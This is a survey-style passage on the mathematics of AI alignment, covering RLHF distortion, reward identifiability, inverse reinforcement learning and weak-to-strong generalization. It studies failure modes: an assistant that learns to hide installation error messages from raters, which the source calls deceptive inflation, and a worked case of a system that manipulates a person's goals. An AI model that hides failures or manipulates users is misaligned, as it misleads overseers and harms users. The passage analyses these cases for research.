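In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. According to the reply, the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution of answers in the comparison data and that of the starting model. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two distributions. For RLHF with clipped rewards and a representative range of KL limits, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic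 factors. If the two distributions match, it is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

In the example, X is 10,000 times as common in the starting model's answers as in the data, so B is at least ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2. The mismatch for Z is much larger. If the compared answers had come from the starting model, most comparisons would have been between X and Y, and RLHF would have ranked X first.

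The two papers differ mainly in whether they assume that the compared answers come from the reference model in the KL term. Gölz and colleagues left that case open. The assumption is reasonable when developers sample pairs from their own starting model. It can fail when they reuse a public dataset or reset the reference model during training without collecting new comparisons. Even when it holds, a distortion of order β allows losses like the one in the opening example.

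### Learning more about each user

The lower bound for all methods depends on each user giving only one comparison. Suppose, in the example with 100 answers, that each user compares one answer with two others. The favourite wins both of its comparisons 26.2% of the time, because the people who love it choose it twice. Any other answer wins both 25% of the time. With enough users, a method that tracks who made each choice can find the favourite.

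Methods that pool all comparisons lose track of which ones came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues proved that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when users give several comparisons. Halpern and colleagues more recently report that two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of tastes, under certain conditions on how utilities depend on known features. Developers could then also pursue goals other than high average utility, such as avoiding answers that a minority finds terrible. A single comparison per person can't support such a goal, because a 50–50 split may mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population strongly disagree.

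A service that knows something about its users can also give different people different answers. If it could recognise the two groups in the opening example, it could give each group its favourite, for an average utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the best single answer.

This is harder when groups overlap, since 20 groups can form about a million combinations, too many to train a separate policy for each. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm keeps one policy per group, combines the policies of all the groups a user belongs to, and updates those policies after that user's comparison. It achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

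They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But if group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the worst case is no better than before.

### When everyone agrees but the reward model does not

Voting theorists also judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. The Borda rule satisfies this axiom, but in 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model can violate unanimity if its rewards must be linear in fixed features. Their theorem, which Halpern and colleagues describe, covers Bradley-Terry fitting and a broad family of other convex losses.

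A small example shows how this can happen. Raters compare every pair of these four answers:

| Answer | Length | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 100 words | 50 |
| Q | 100 words | 51 |
| R | 200 words | 50 |
| S | 400 words | 100 |

Eighty percent of the raters always prefer the longer answer, and the other 20% prefer the shorter one. If two answers are equally long, every rater prefers the more accurate one. P and Q are equally long and Q is more accurate, so everyone prefers Q. But the best linear fit adds 0.99 to the reward for every 100 words and subtracts 1.17 for every 50 points of accuracy, so it ranks P above Q.

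The negative weight on accuracy comes from the comparisons with S. R, with 100 extra words, beats P 80% of the time. S has 300 extra words but also wins only 80% of the time, because the raters don't care how much longer an answer is. A reward based on length alone would predict too many wins for S. S also differs in its high accuracy, so the fit corrects the prediction by penalising accuracy. The unanimous vote for Q pushes the weight up, but only weakly, because P and Q differ by a single point.

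If each answer could have its own score, the reward model would rank Q above P. But a reward model has to share parameters between answers in order to score new ones. Later work by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy extended the negative result beyond linear rewards. The theorems show that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Developers could look for them by checking the fitted reward on pairs on which all raters agree.

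### The cost of reaching agreement

An alternative to pooling people's choices is to let people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asked how much communication this takes. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of a task's D possible states. The agents start with different information and different prior beliefs about which state is true. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, any two agents' estimates of each objective differ by at most ε.

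Nayebi proved that in some cases every procedure needs at least on the order of

M N² log(1/ε) bits.

The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and messages that always arrive intact. Leaving out constants, 10 agents with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01 need about 660,000 bits, less than a short audio clip. A million agents need about 7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should agree on a short list of objectives. The bound supports this if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every state needs its own. For a moderate number of objectives and agents, the bound is not an obstacle.

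The number of states matters more, and the best known procedure shows why:

1. For each objective, the agents take turns announcing their current estimates. As long as they disagree, some agent is surprised within about N messages and can rule out states it had thought possible.
2. Each agent can narrow down its information at most about D times. After on the order of N²D messages, the agents' beliefs are therefore consistent with a common prior.
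3. The agents adopt that prior and continue until their estimates are close, which takes on the order of N⁷/(εδ)² further messages for each objective.

The total for all M objectives is of order M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). If a task has 100 yes-or-no features, D is 2^100, which makes the first term impractically large. The term is this large because there is no common prior. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), cites Scott Aaronson's result that two agents who share a prior need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are, or about 1,000 when ε = δ = 0.1.

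Nayebi also proved a lower bound of order M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are initially. The bound matches the procedure's first term when ν is a constant, but it applies only to procedures that first establish a common prior in a particular way and in which each bit changes the likelihood of a message by at most a constant factor. It also requires the agents' initial information to have a particular structure. A version of the procedure in which agents announce only "low", "medium" or "high" can meet the condition on bits with slightly more communication. The lower bound for procedures in general doesn't include D, so a faster procedure may exist.

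The model covers disagreement about facts better than disagreement about values. All agents estimate the same objectives, so two people who both knew the true state would agree. But the two groups of users in the opening example could know everything about A and B and still want different answers.

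## What feedback cannot reveal about a person's goals

A learner may fail to find out what someone wants because it has too little data, in which case developers can use the sample complexity to work out how much more to collect. It may also fail because two different goals would produce exactly the same data. A goal is identifiable if unlimited feedback of a given kind would distinguish it from every other goal. Pooled comparisons from people with different tastes don't identify the best answer, but feedback can fail to identify a goal even when it comes from one person whose tastes never change.

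The classic case is inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), assuming that the person acts optimally, and recognised that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. More sensible reward functions can be just as hard to tell apart. If the motorway is both faster and cheaper, a driver who always takes it may care about time, money or both.

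### When the ambiguity is harmless

If all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same policy, it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward each kind of feedback fails to detect. In their setting, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′, and a factor γ below 1 discounts the rewards of each later step. Three changes are especially important:

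- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ assigns any number to each situation. With γ = 0.9, setting Φ to 10 for one situation adds a bonus of 9 for arriving there and a penalty of 10 for leaving. If the person leaves one step later, the discounted penalty is also 9, so the two cancel.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.
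- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

None of these affects the best policy in the environment where the learner collected the data. The table assumes unlimited feedback and omits rewards for impossible steps, which no feedback reveals.

| Feedback | Changes it cannot detect | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect planner, showing every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes |
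| Behaviour with errors that are rarer when they cost more | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting point | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | The same shaping, scaling, and sometimes changes in the relative size of reward gaps | Not always |
| Error-free choices between gambles over trajectories | The same shaping, scaling | Yes |

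Error-free comparisons are the least informative because they reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Wang and colleagues proved that this order can leave the best policy unknown. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who chooses A over B 73% of the time reveals a reward gap of 1, but someone who never erred would choose A every time, whatever the size of the gap.

Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the errors. If the person slipped 10% of the time whatever the options, as with randomly flipped labels, the slips would not show how much the person prefers one option to another. Asking the person to choose between a fair result and a gamble on an excellent or a terrible one is more direct, and it works even if the person makes no errors.

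### Using the reward somewhere else

A reward that gives the right policy in one environment may give the wrong one in another. Suppose a commuter can take the train, which is worth 8 under any reward considered here, or drive, which gets them to work on time 90% of the time. If the true reward is 10 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late, driving is worth 9 on average. Driving is also worth 9 if the reward is 0 for arriving on time and 90 for arriving late, so the commuter's choice to drive fits both rewards. If roadworks then raise the chance of being late to 50%, driving is worth 5 under the true reward but 45 under the other. A system that had learned the second reward would still recommend driving, although the train is now better.

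Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, the learned reward can imply any value for that action. The proof applies when the reward depends on the action's outcome, as it does in the commuter example. Observing the commuter under both conditions would solve the problem, because only rewards of 10 and 0 average 9 under one condition and 5 under the other. Combining several kinds of feedback from one environment usually helps less, because most kinds leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined.

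### Goals and planning ability

So far, the learner has known how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. The learner sees the resulting behaviour, p(R), perfectly and in every situation, and has to work out both R and p.

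Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket every week. At least four explanations fit:

| Goal | How the person plans |
|---|---|
| To have more money | Overestimates the chance of winning and picks the option that seems best |
| To enjoy the game | Judges the odds correctly and picks the best option |
| None | Buys a ticket whatever the goal |
| To have less money | Overestimates the chance of winning and picks the option that seems worst |

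A helpful assistant would discourage the first person and sell tickets to the second. As in the last row, a planner that maximises a reward R always acts exactly like one that minimises −R. Observing behaviour in more environments can't tell the two apart, because they act alike in all of them. Any other reward also fits the behaviour if we pair it with a planner that ignores its goal.

An assistant that cannot tell whether a person's reward is R or −R risks at least half of the greatest possible regret, whatever policy it follows. Suppose its policy has value v under R, and the best and worst policies under R have values b and w. Its regret is b − v if the person's reward is R, and v − w if it is −R. These add up to b − w, the greatest possible regret, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

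A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward, and argue that this fails:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the behaviour, and the instruction to do so is short. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
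2. A few extra lines turn a description of the behaviour into an empty explanation, such as "this person has no goals and does the following". Empty explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Turning an explanation (p, R) into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two have nearly the same length.

They also argue, though they do not prove it, that any explanation people would accept is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the argument holds only for languages in which the steps above are short. Preferring simpler explanations still fails when running time is counted as well as length.

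The ambiguity also affects systems that can influence people. Suppose leaving a person alone is worth 0.5 to that person. Manipulating them into wanting something easy to provide is worth 1 if the new wish counts as their real goal, and 0.49 if it does not. A system that assigns a 5% probability to the new wish counting expects 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.49 ≈ 0.52 from manipulation, so it manipulates the person because this is more than 0.5.

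### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but even modest ones narrow the possible goals considerably. For example, assuming that people pick the better of two options more often than not rules out −R. The Bradley-Terry model includes this assumption, along with a much stronger one about how the error rate depends on the reward gap.

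Other kinds of feedback can also help. For example, we could pay the lottery player to estimate the odds of various games. Consistently high estimates would favour the first explanation over the second, provided the player wants the payment and has the same bias when buying real tickets. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested a method that learns the planner and the reward in separate steps, and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

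Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe that his confidence shows he has the better hand. Both explanations fit the call, but she would base her decision on the cards in the first case and on Bob's manner in the second. Someone who could see which information she used could tell which explanation was right, if they knew what the signals in her brain stood for.

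Learning a person's goal from any evidence requires an assumption that links the evidence to the goal. Even saying "I want to win" is behaviour, and a planner that minimised its reward would say the opposite of what it wanted. The theorem therefore rules out learning goals from behaviour without assumptions about people, but it doesn't show that the necessary assumptions are hard to find.

### Which wrong models of people are tolerable

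Any simple model of people will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) asked which errors a learner can tolerate in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One standard model is Boltzmann rationality, in which a person takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where the value includes later rewards. The Bradley-Terry model is the case of two options with β = 1.

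If the learner assumes β = 1 when the true value is 2, it infers reward gaps twice as large as the real ones. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the ranking of policies, but in RLHF it has the same effect as halving the KL penalty's weight τ. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is certain to preserve the ranking of all policies.

A learner can still identify the best policy under more kinds of error. The person only has to take the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. For example, a rater might be careful with medical questions (β = 2) and careless with poems (β = 0.5). If the better answer is ahead by 1 point in both cases, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 2 and 0.5. It still identifies the better answer to each prompt, but it gives medicine four times too much weight relative to poems when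 it compares a chatbot that is good at one with a chatbot that is good at the other. A learner that assumes perfect planning lacks this tolerance because its model doesn't allow for any error.

Errors about patience are more serious. Suppose a person can have something worth 1 now or something worth 1.5 one step later, and discounts by γ = 0.5 per step, so the later option counts as 0.75. A learner that knows the first option is worth 1 but assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the later option is worth 0.75/0.9 ≈ 0.83, and wrongly ranks it below the first.

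In the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor γ can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Potential shaping cancels out only at the right γ. If the learner uses 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, shaping leaves a bonus each time the person arrives in a situation. The bonus is 1% of that situation's potential Φ, which can be arbitrarily large. A small error in the probabilities of different outcomes can be just as damaging.

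Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. This happens when a person is nearly indifferent between options. If someone chooses A 50.1% of the time and the learner estimates 49.9%, the learner infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate expect rewards that make someone nearly indifferent to be rare, and suggest excluding those very close to zero.

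### Preparing for the worst case

When several rewards fit the feedback, most methods pick one arbitrarily. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead consider all of these rewards, which they call the feasible set. They choose the output with the smallest worst-case error over that set and report that error.

In one example, a simulated user named Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. The task is to estimate how much better steering right is for her than steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six demonstrations and comparisons, any difference between −0.62 and 1.02 is still possible. The method outputs the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive numbers, the feedback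 does not show which direction Alice prefers, so developers should collect more before they rely on the estimate.

The bound depends on the assumptions that define the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm can learn from imperfect demonstrations, but it must be given a limit on how far they may fall short of the best policy. Without a limit, the demonstrations would not rule out any reward, which is again Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. If the limit is too strict, the true reward may lie outside the feasible set and the bound can fail.

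### Raters who see only part of what happened

RLHF usually assumes that raters see everything that matters. In a 2017 experiment by Dario Amodei and colleagues, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball without grasping it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only part of a trajectory, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the expected rewards under that belief. The rater otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the data are unlimited. Under these assumptions, standard RLHF finds the policy that looks best to the rater.

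In one example, an assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A rater who sees no message considers the two equally likely, and so estimates the reward as −3, the average of −6 for a failed installation and 0 for no attempt.

| What happened | What the log shows | True reward | Rater's estimate |
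|---|---|---|---|
| The installation failed openly | An error message | −5 | −5 |
| The installation failed and the assistant hid it | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| The assistant did not try | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

A hidden failure is 1 point worse than an open one but looks 2 points better, so the rater prefers it 88% of the time. A million comparisons would only measure that 88% more precisely. When labels are flipped at random, the majority still favours the better answer, but here the errors are systematic, so most comparisons favour the worse one. In the experiment, where half the installations succeeded, standard RLHF produced a policy that suppressed error messages. The policy would have stopped doing so only if the rater had put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

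Lang and colleagues proved that something of this kind must happen whenever the rater's limited view leads RLHF to the wrong policy. For each policy, let J be its true value and J_obs its value as the rater sees it. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates the policy's trajectories. The theorem compares a policy that maximizes J but that RLHF would not choose with one that RLHF would choose but that has a lower J. It assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees.

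1. By definition, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.
2. RLHF's policy has a higher J_obs than the truly best policy but a lower J. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.
3. If E⁺ is higher, the policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.
4. If E⁻ is lower, the policy has given up true value while correcting the rater's underestimates. They call this overjustification.

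Neither requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification appears in a second example, in which a successful installation normally leaves no message. Suppose success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and half of all attempts succeed. The assistant can also print a long log that proves success but lowers the value to the user by 1. A rater who sees no message assigns probability q to the installation having succeeded. RLHF teaches the assistant to print the long log if q is below 30%, and not to try at all if q is above 30%, because doing nothing looks like a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible failure. No value of q leads to the best policy, which is to attempt the installation and keep the log short.

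### Correcting for what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues proved that if developers know exactly what the rater believes and take it into account, the rater's comparisons determine the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant and any changes that never affect the rater's expectations. In the example with the long log, no such changes exist, so the rewards are identifiable. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the comparisons determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. Some reward functions that fit the data still favour hiding errors.

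In tests on four versions of these examples, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that modelled the rater's beliefs found it three times, once by luck. If the rewards are identifiable, a sufficiently small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred rewards.

Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible trajectory is unrealistic, however. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security hole. The rater's score is the sum of the rewards for the features that the rater believes are present.

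Suppose a rater gives a program 2 points because it seems valid and otherwise unremarkable, but misses its security hole. If the rater misses the hole in every program that has one, the scores show that validity is worth 2 points but give no information about the value of holes, so a reward that favours holes fits the data perfectly. Now suppose the rater notices the hole in another valid program and gives that program −3. A hole must therefore be worth −5, and the first program's true score is 2 − 5 = −3. If the developers know what the rater noticed in each program, one example that the rater understood is enough to correct the score of another that the rater misread.

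In general, the rewards are identifiable if the developers can obtain the true features of every possible trajectory by adding and subtracting multiples of the feature lists that the rater believed in. Lang and Forré also show that developers who don't know the rater's exact features can use a larger set, provided that it can express both the true rewards and the rater's scores, and that the scores determine the rewards uniquely when this larger set is used. Lang and Forré suggest taking such a set from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested the idea. A larger set also tends to require more examples. If 10,000 features can vary independently and nothing else is known about their rewards, the rater has to score at least 10,000 examples and notice each feature in at least one of them.

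## A weak supervisor training a stronger model

A model may understand a program better than the person who rates it. If that person's labels are the only feedback, the model might learn to repeat the rater's mistakes, or it might learn the task that the rater had in mind and do it better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into an experiment at OpenAI by replacing the human with a small language model:

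1. Train the small model, the teacher, on correct labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

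Students from the GPT-4 family nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A bonus for confident predictions, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student |
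| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, up to about 40% with teachers closer in size | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting human preferences between chatbot answers | About 10% | Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The results were weakest on the last task, which RLHF depends on. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without improvements, RLHF would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability.

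Students also copied some of their teachers' errors, though larger students copied fewer than smaller ones. On the language benchmarks, stopping each run when the student performed best would have recovered another 15 points, but identifying that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, plain training should lead the student to imitate its teacher perfectly, with no improvement over the teacher.

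Noise-tolerant learning does not explain the gain, because a small model's errors are often systematic, unlike random flips.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave an early theoretical explanation. In their setting the labels are numbers, and a model's error is the mean squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The student picks the function in its class that is closest to the teacher's labels. The remaining mean squared difference between student and teacher is called the misfit. If the class contains the target and is convex, meaning that it also contains every weighted average of two of its members, then

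student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

The proof treats each function as a point in space, where the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their functions. Let w be the teacher, s the student and g the target.

1. Both s and g are in the class, so by convexity the whole straight line between them is too.
2. No point on that line is closer to w than s is, because s is the closest point in the class.
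3. The angle at s between the directions to w and to g is therefore at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from s towards g would also lead closer to w.
4. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. So the squared distance from w to g, which is the teacher's error, is at least the misfit plus the student's error.

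Suppose three answers deserve 2, 4 and 6 points, and the student can only give evenly spaced scores. The teacher gives 3, 3 and 7, so its mean squared error is 1. The student learns the closest evenly spaced scores to the teacher's, which are 2⅓, 4⅓ and 6⅓. The misfit is 8/9 and the student's error is 1/9, which add up to 1. The student removes the uneven spacing in the teacher's scores but keeps their average overrating of a third of a point. A teacher that gave 3, 5 and 7 would also have an error of 1, but the student would copy those evenly spaced scores exactly and have the same error.

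The theorem is attractive because developers can measure the misfit without correct labels. But if the target lies outside the student's class, the misfit can reflect a loss of accuracy rather than a gain. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models so that the better one taught, the student was worse than its teacher by an amount that matched the misfit. The larger model is also not always the better one. With little pretraining data, the smaller network learned more useful features, and the larger one lost accuracy as its student.

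If the best function in the class has a small error ε, the bound weakens by an amount of order √ε. A finite sample of n labels adds terms that shrink only as n^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In a test on predicting a chemical property of molecules, the teacher's error minus the misfit correctly identified the best of eight students but underestimated that student's error, giving 0.90 when the true value was 1.07.

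### Dropping convexity

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the theorem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Because fine-tuning a whole neural network does not search a convex class, they also replaced the convex class with weighted averages of k strong models, which adds an error that vanishes as k grows.

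Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a target inside the class. Their inequality holds on average over the randomness of training both models, and it has a correction term:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + 2 · √(student's error) · r.

This version is for squared loss. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, different teachers could lead to the same student. The quantity r is the root-mean-square distance between the student and the average of the teachers that could have produced it. If the student equals that average, r is zero and the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit.

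If the teacher's error is 1, the misfit is 0.5 and r = 0.1, the student's error is at most 0.66. Once r reaches 0.25, the inequality no longer guarantees any improvement. Xu and colleagues prove for one kind of linear regression that r tends to zero as the student grows, while the misfit does not. In general nobody can compute the average teacher, but training on the combined labels of several teachers may approximate it. Averaging removes errors that vary between teachers, but errors that all the teachers share remain, and a student that matches the average will make them too.

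### Stopping before the errors arrive

A student that can represent all of its teacher's errors may still learn them more slowly than the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in random-feature networks, which are very simple models with two layers. The first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the weights that combine its outputs. Teacher and student differ only in size, and neither is pretrained.

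The teacher fits the target as well as its few features allow, so its error is perpendicular to its predictions. Suppose the error's mean square is 10% of the target's. In the simplest case, the teacher then reproduces the target at 90% of its true strength and adds spurious patterns whose mean square is 9% of the target's. The missing tenth of the target adds another 0.1² = 1%, for a total of 10%.

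The student starts from zero and learns each pattern at its own speed. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern with speed ψ. The table uses a speed of 1 for the target and 0.01 for the spurious patterns.

| Training time | Share learned of the teacher's version of the target | Share learned of the spurious patterns | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 18.6% |
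| 10 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | Nearly 100% | 10.0% |

At time 10 the student's error is about one ninth of its teacher's, and by time 1,000 the student has become a copy of the teacher. The student's error never falls below 1%, the square of the teacher's 10%, because training from zero can scale the teacher's patterns down but not up, so the student cannot restore the tenth that is missing from them.

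Medvedev and colleagues proved that a floor of this kind holds for any features, including pretrained ones, and for a broad class of learning rules. The student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error, so a teacher with 90% error cannot produce a student with less than about 61%. Passing the labels through a chain of such students does not remove the floor, since each student can only shrink the labels it receives. A student can get below the floor if it starts from good predictions instead of from zero, as a well-pretrained model might.

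How close students come to this floor depends on the network. For networks with only linear units, the 2025 paper proved that the student's error can fall to the square of the teacher's, up to minor factors. For networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, it proved an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2, under a technical assumption. Ignoring constants, a teacher with 1% error gives a student with 0.1% error, compared with 0.01% for an exponent of 2.

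*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) shows that the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's for ReLU networks too. The result assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, an assumption that simulations support. It also requires the target to be a spherical harmonic (a wave-like pattern on a sphere) of a single degree.

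For mixed targets, the best time to stop training may differ between components. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the student takes so long to learn a faint, complicated component that it also learns the teacher's errors on the main one, and the best possible exponent falls to 5/3. In another, the teacher has too few features to represent the faint component, so the student improves by at most a constant factor, whenever training stops. Because the best stopping time depends on the target, developers cannot determine it from the teacher's labels.

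These floors apply to squared error. Classification can tolerate larger errors because only the sign of a prediction matters, and a prediction that is a tenth of the correct size still has the right sign. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) study a classification model in which the teacher's labels are close to random guesses. Depending on the conditions, the student either generalises successfully or also ends up guessing.

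### Networks that learn their own features

The features of a random-feature network never change, so it lacks much of what makes neural networks powerful. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a student that learns its features by gradient descent. Each item contains two signals that indicate its class, plus noise. Some signals are easy, and others are hard because they appear with either sign in the same class, like a picture and its negative, so a linear teacher cannot use them.

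In the simulation, 40% of items have only easy signals, 30% have one of each kind and 30% have only hard signals. The teacher has to guess on the last group, which should give it about 15% error, and its measured accuracy was 85.1%. It labels the mixed items correctly by relying on the easy signal, which gives the student correctly labeled examples of hard signals. Per 100 items, hard signals appear about 60 times with a correct label and 30 times with a wrong one, so the student can learn them even though the teacher cannot.

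Whether it does so depends on the amount of data and the length of training:

- With 75 examples, the student memorised the noise in each item. It fitted every label, right or wrong, and was about as accurate as its teacher on new items.
- With 2,000 examples, it again fitted the wrong labels, but it also learned enough about the hard signals to beat its teacher. Oh and colleagues proved that the change from failure to success happens at a threshold that they determine up to a constant factor.
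- With 20,000 examples, the student learned the signals before it could memorise the noise. Early in training it was nearly perfect on new items while still disagreeing with the teacher's wrong labels. Further training then destroyed most of the gain.

A theorem establishes the early success with abundant data. At the right moment in training, the student gives the true answer even for the items that the teacher mislabelled. The later decline has been observed but not proved, though Oh and colleagues offer an explanation. Under the logistic loss, an example that the student fits confidently has little further influence. If the student's score favours the true class by 3, a correctly labelled item has 5% of the maximum influence and a wrongly labelled one has 95%. The wrong labels make up 15% of the data, so their total influence is then about 3.5 times that of the correct labels.

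Another experiment used modified images of handwritten digits, and the gains were small. The student trailed its teacher by 1.4 percentage points with 500 examples, then led by 2.4 with 1,000 and 0.7 with 2,500. Results varied by one to four points between runs, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the predicted rise and fall.

### Choosing a teacher

If a student filters out some errors and keeps others, the most accurate teacher may not produce the most accurate student. In the example with three scores, a teacher that gives 3, 2 and 7 has an error of 2, twice that of the earlier teachers. But the evenly spaced scores closest to these are 2, 4 and 6, which are the correct scores, so its student has no error.

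*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, November 2026) develops this point for students that learn linearly from their labels. It constructs two cases in which the teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the teachers' largest errors are of a kind that the student can represent. In a simulated collection of teachers with structured errors, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction. All the data are synthetic, so it is still unknown how often real teachers differ this much.

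We cannot tell from unlabelled data whether training the student will reduce the error. In one example, two possible targets fit the same teacher labels and the same trained student. Training the student reduces the error from 11.25 to 8.25 if one target is true, but raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 if the other is. The misfit theorem does not apply because neither target is in the student's class.

A modest number of correct labels is enough to choose good proportions for mixing several teachers' labels. With m teachers and n correct labels, the expected loss from mixing in the wrong proportions is at most about (m − 1)/n, if the labels have a mean square of at most 1. With 8 teachers, 700 correct labels keep this loss to at most about 0.01, however many features the student has.

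### A student that chooses where to err

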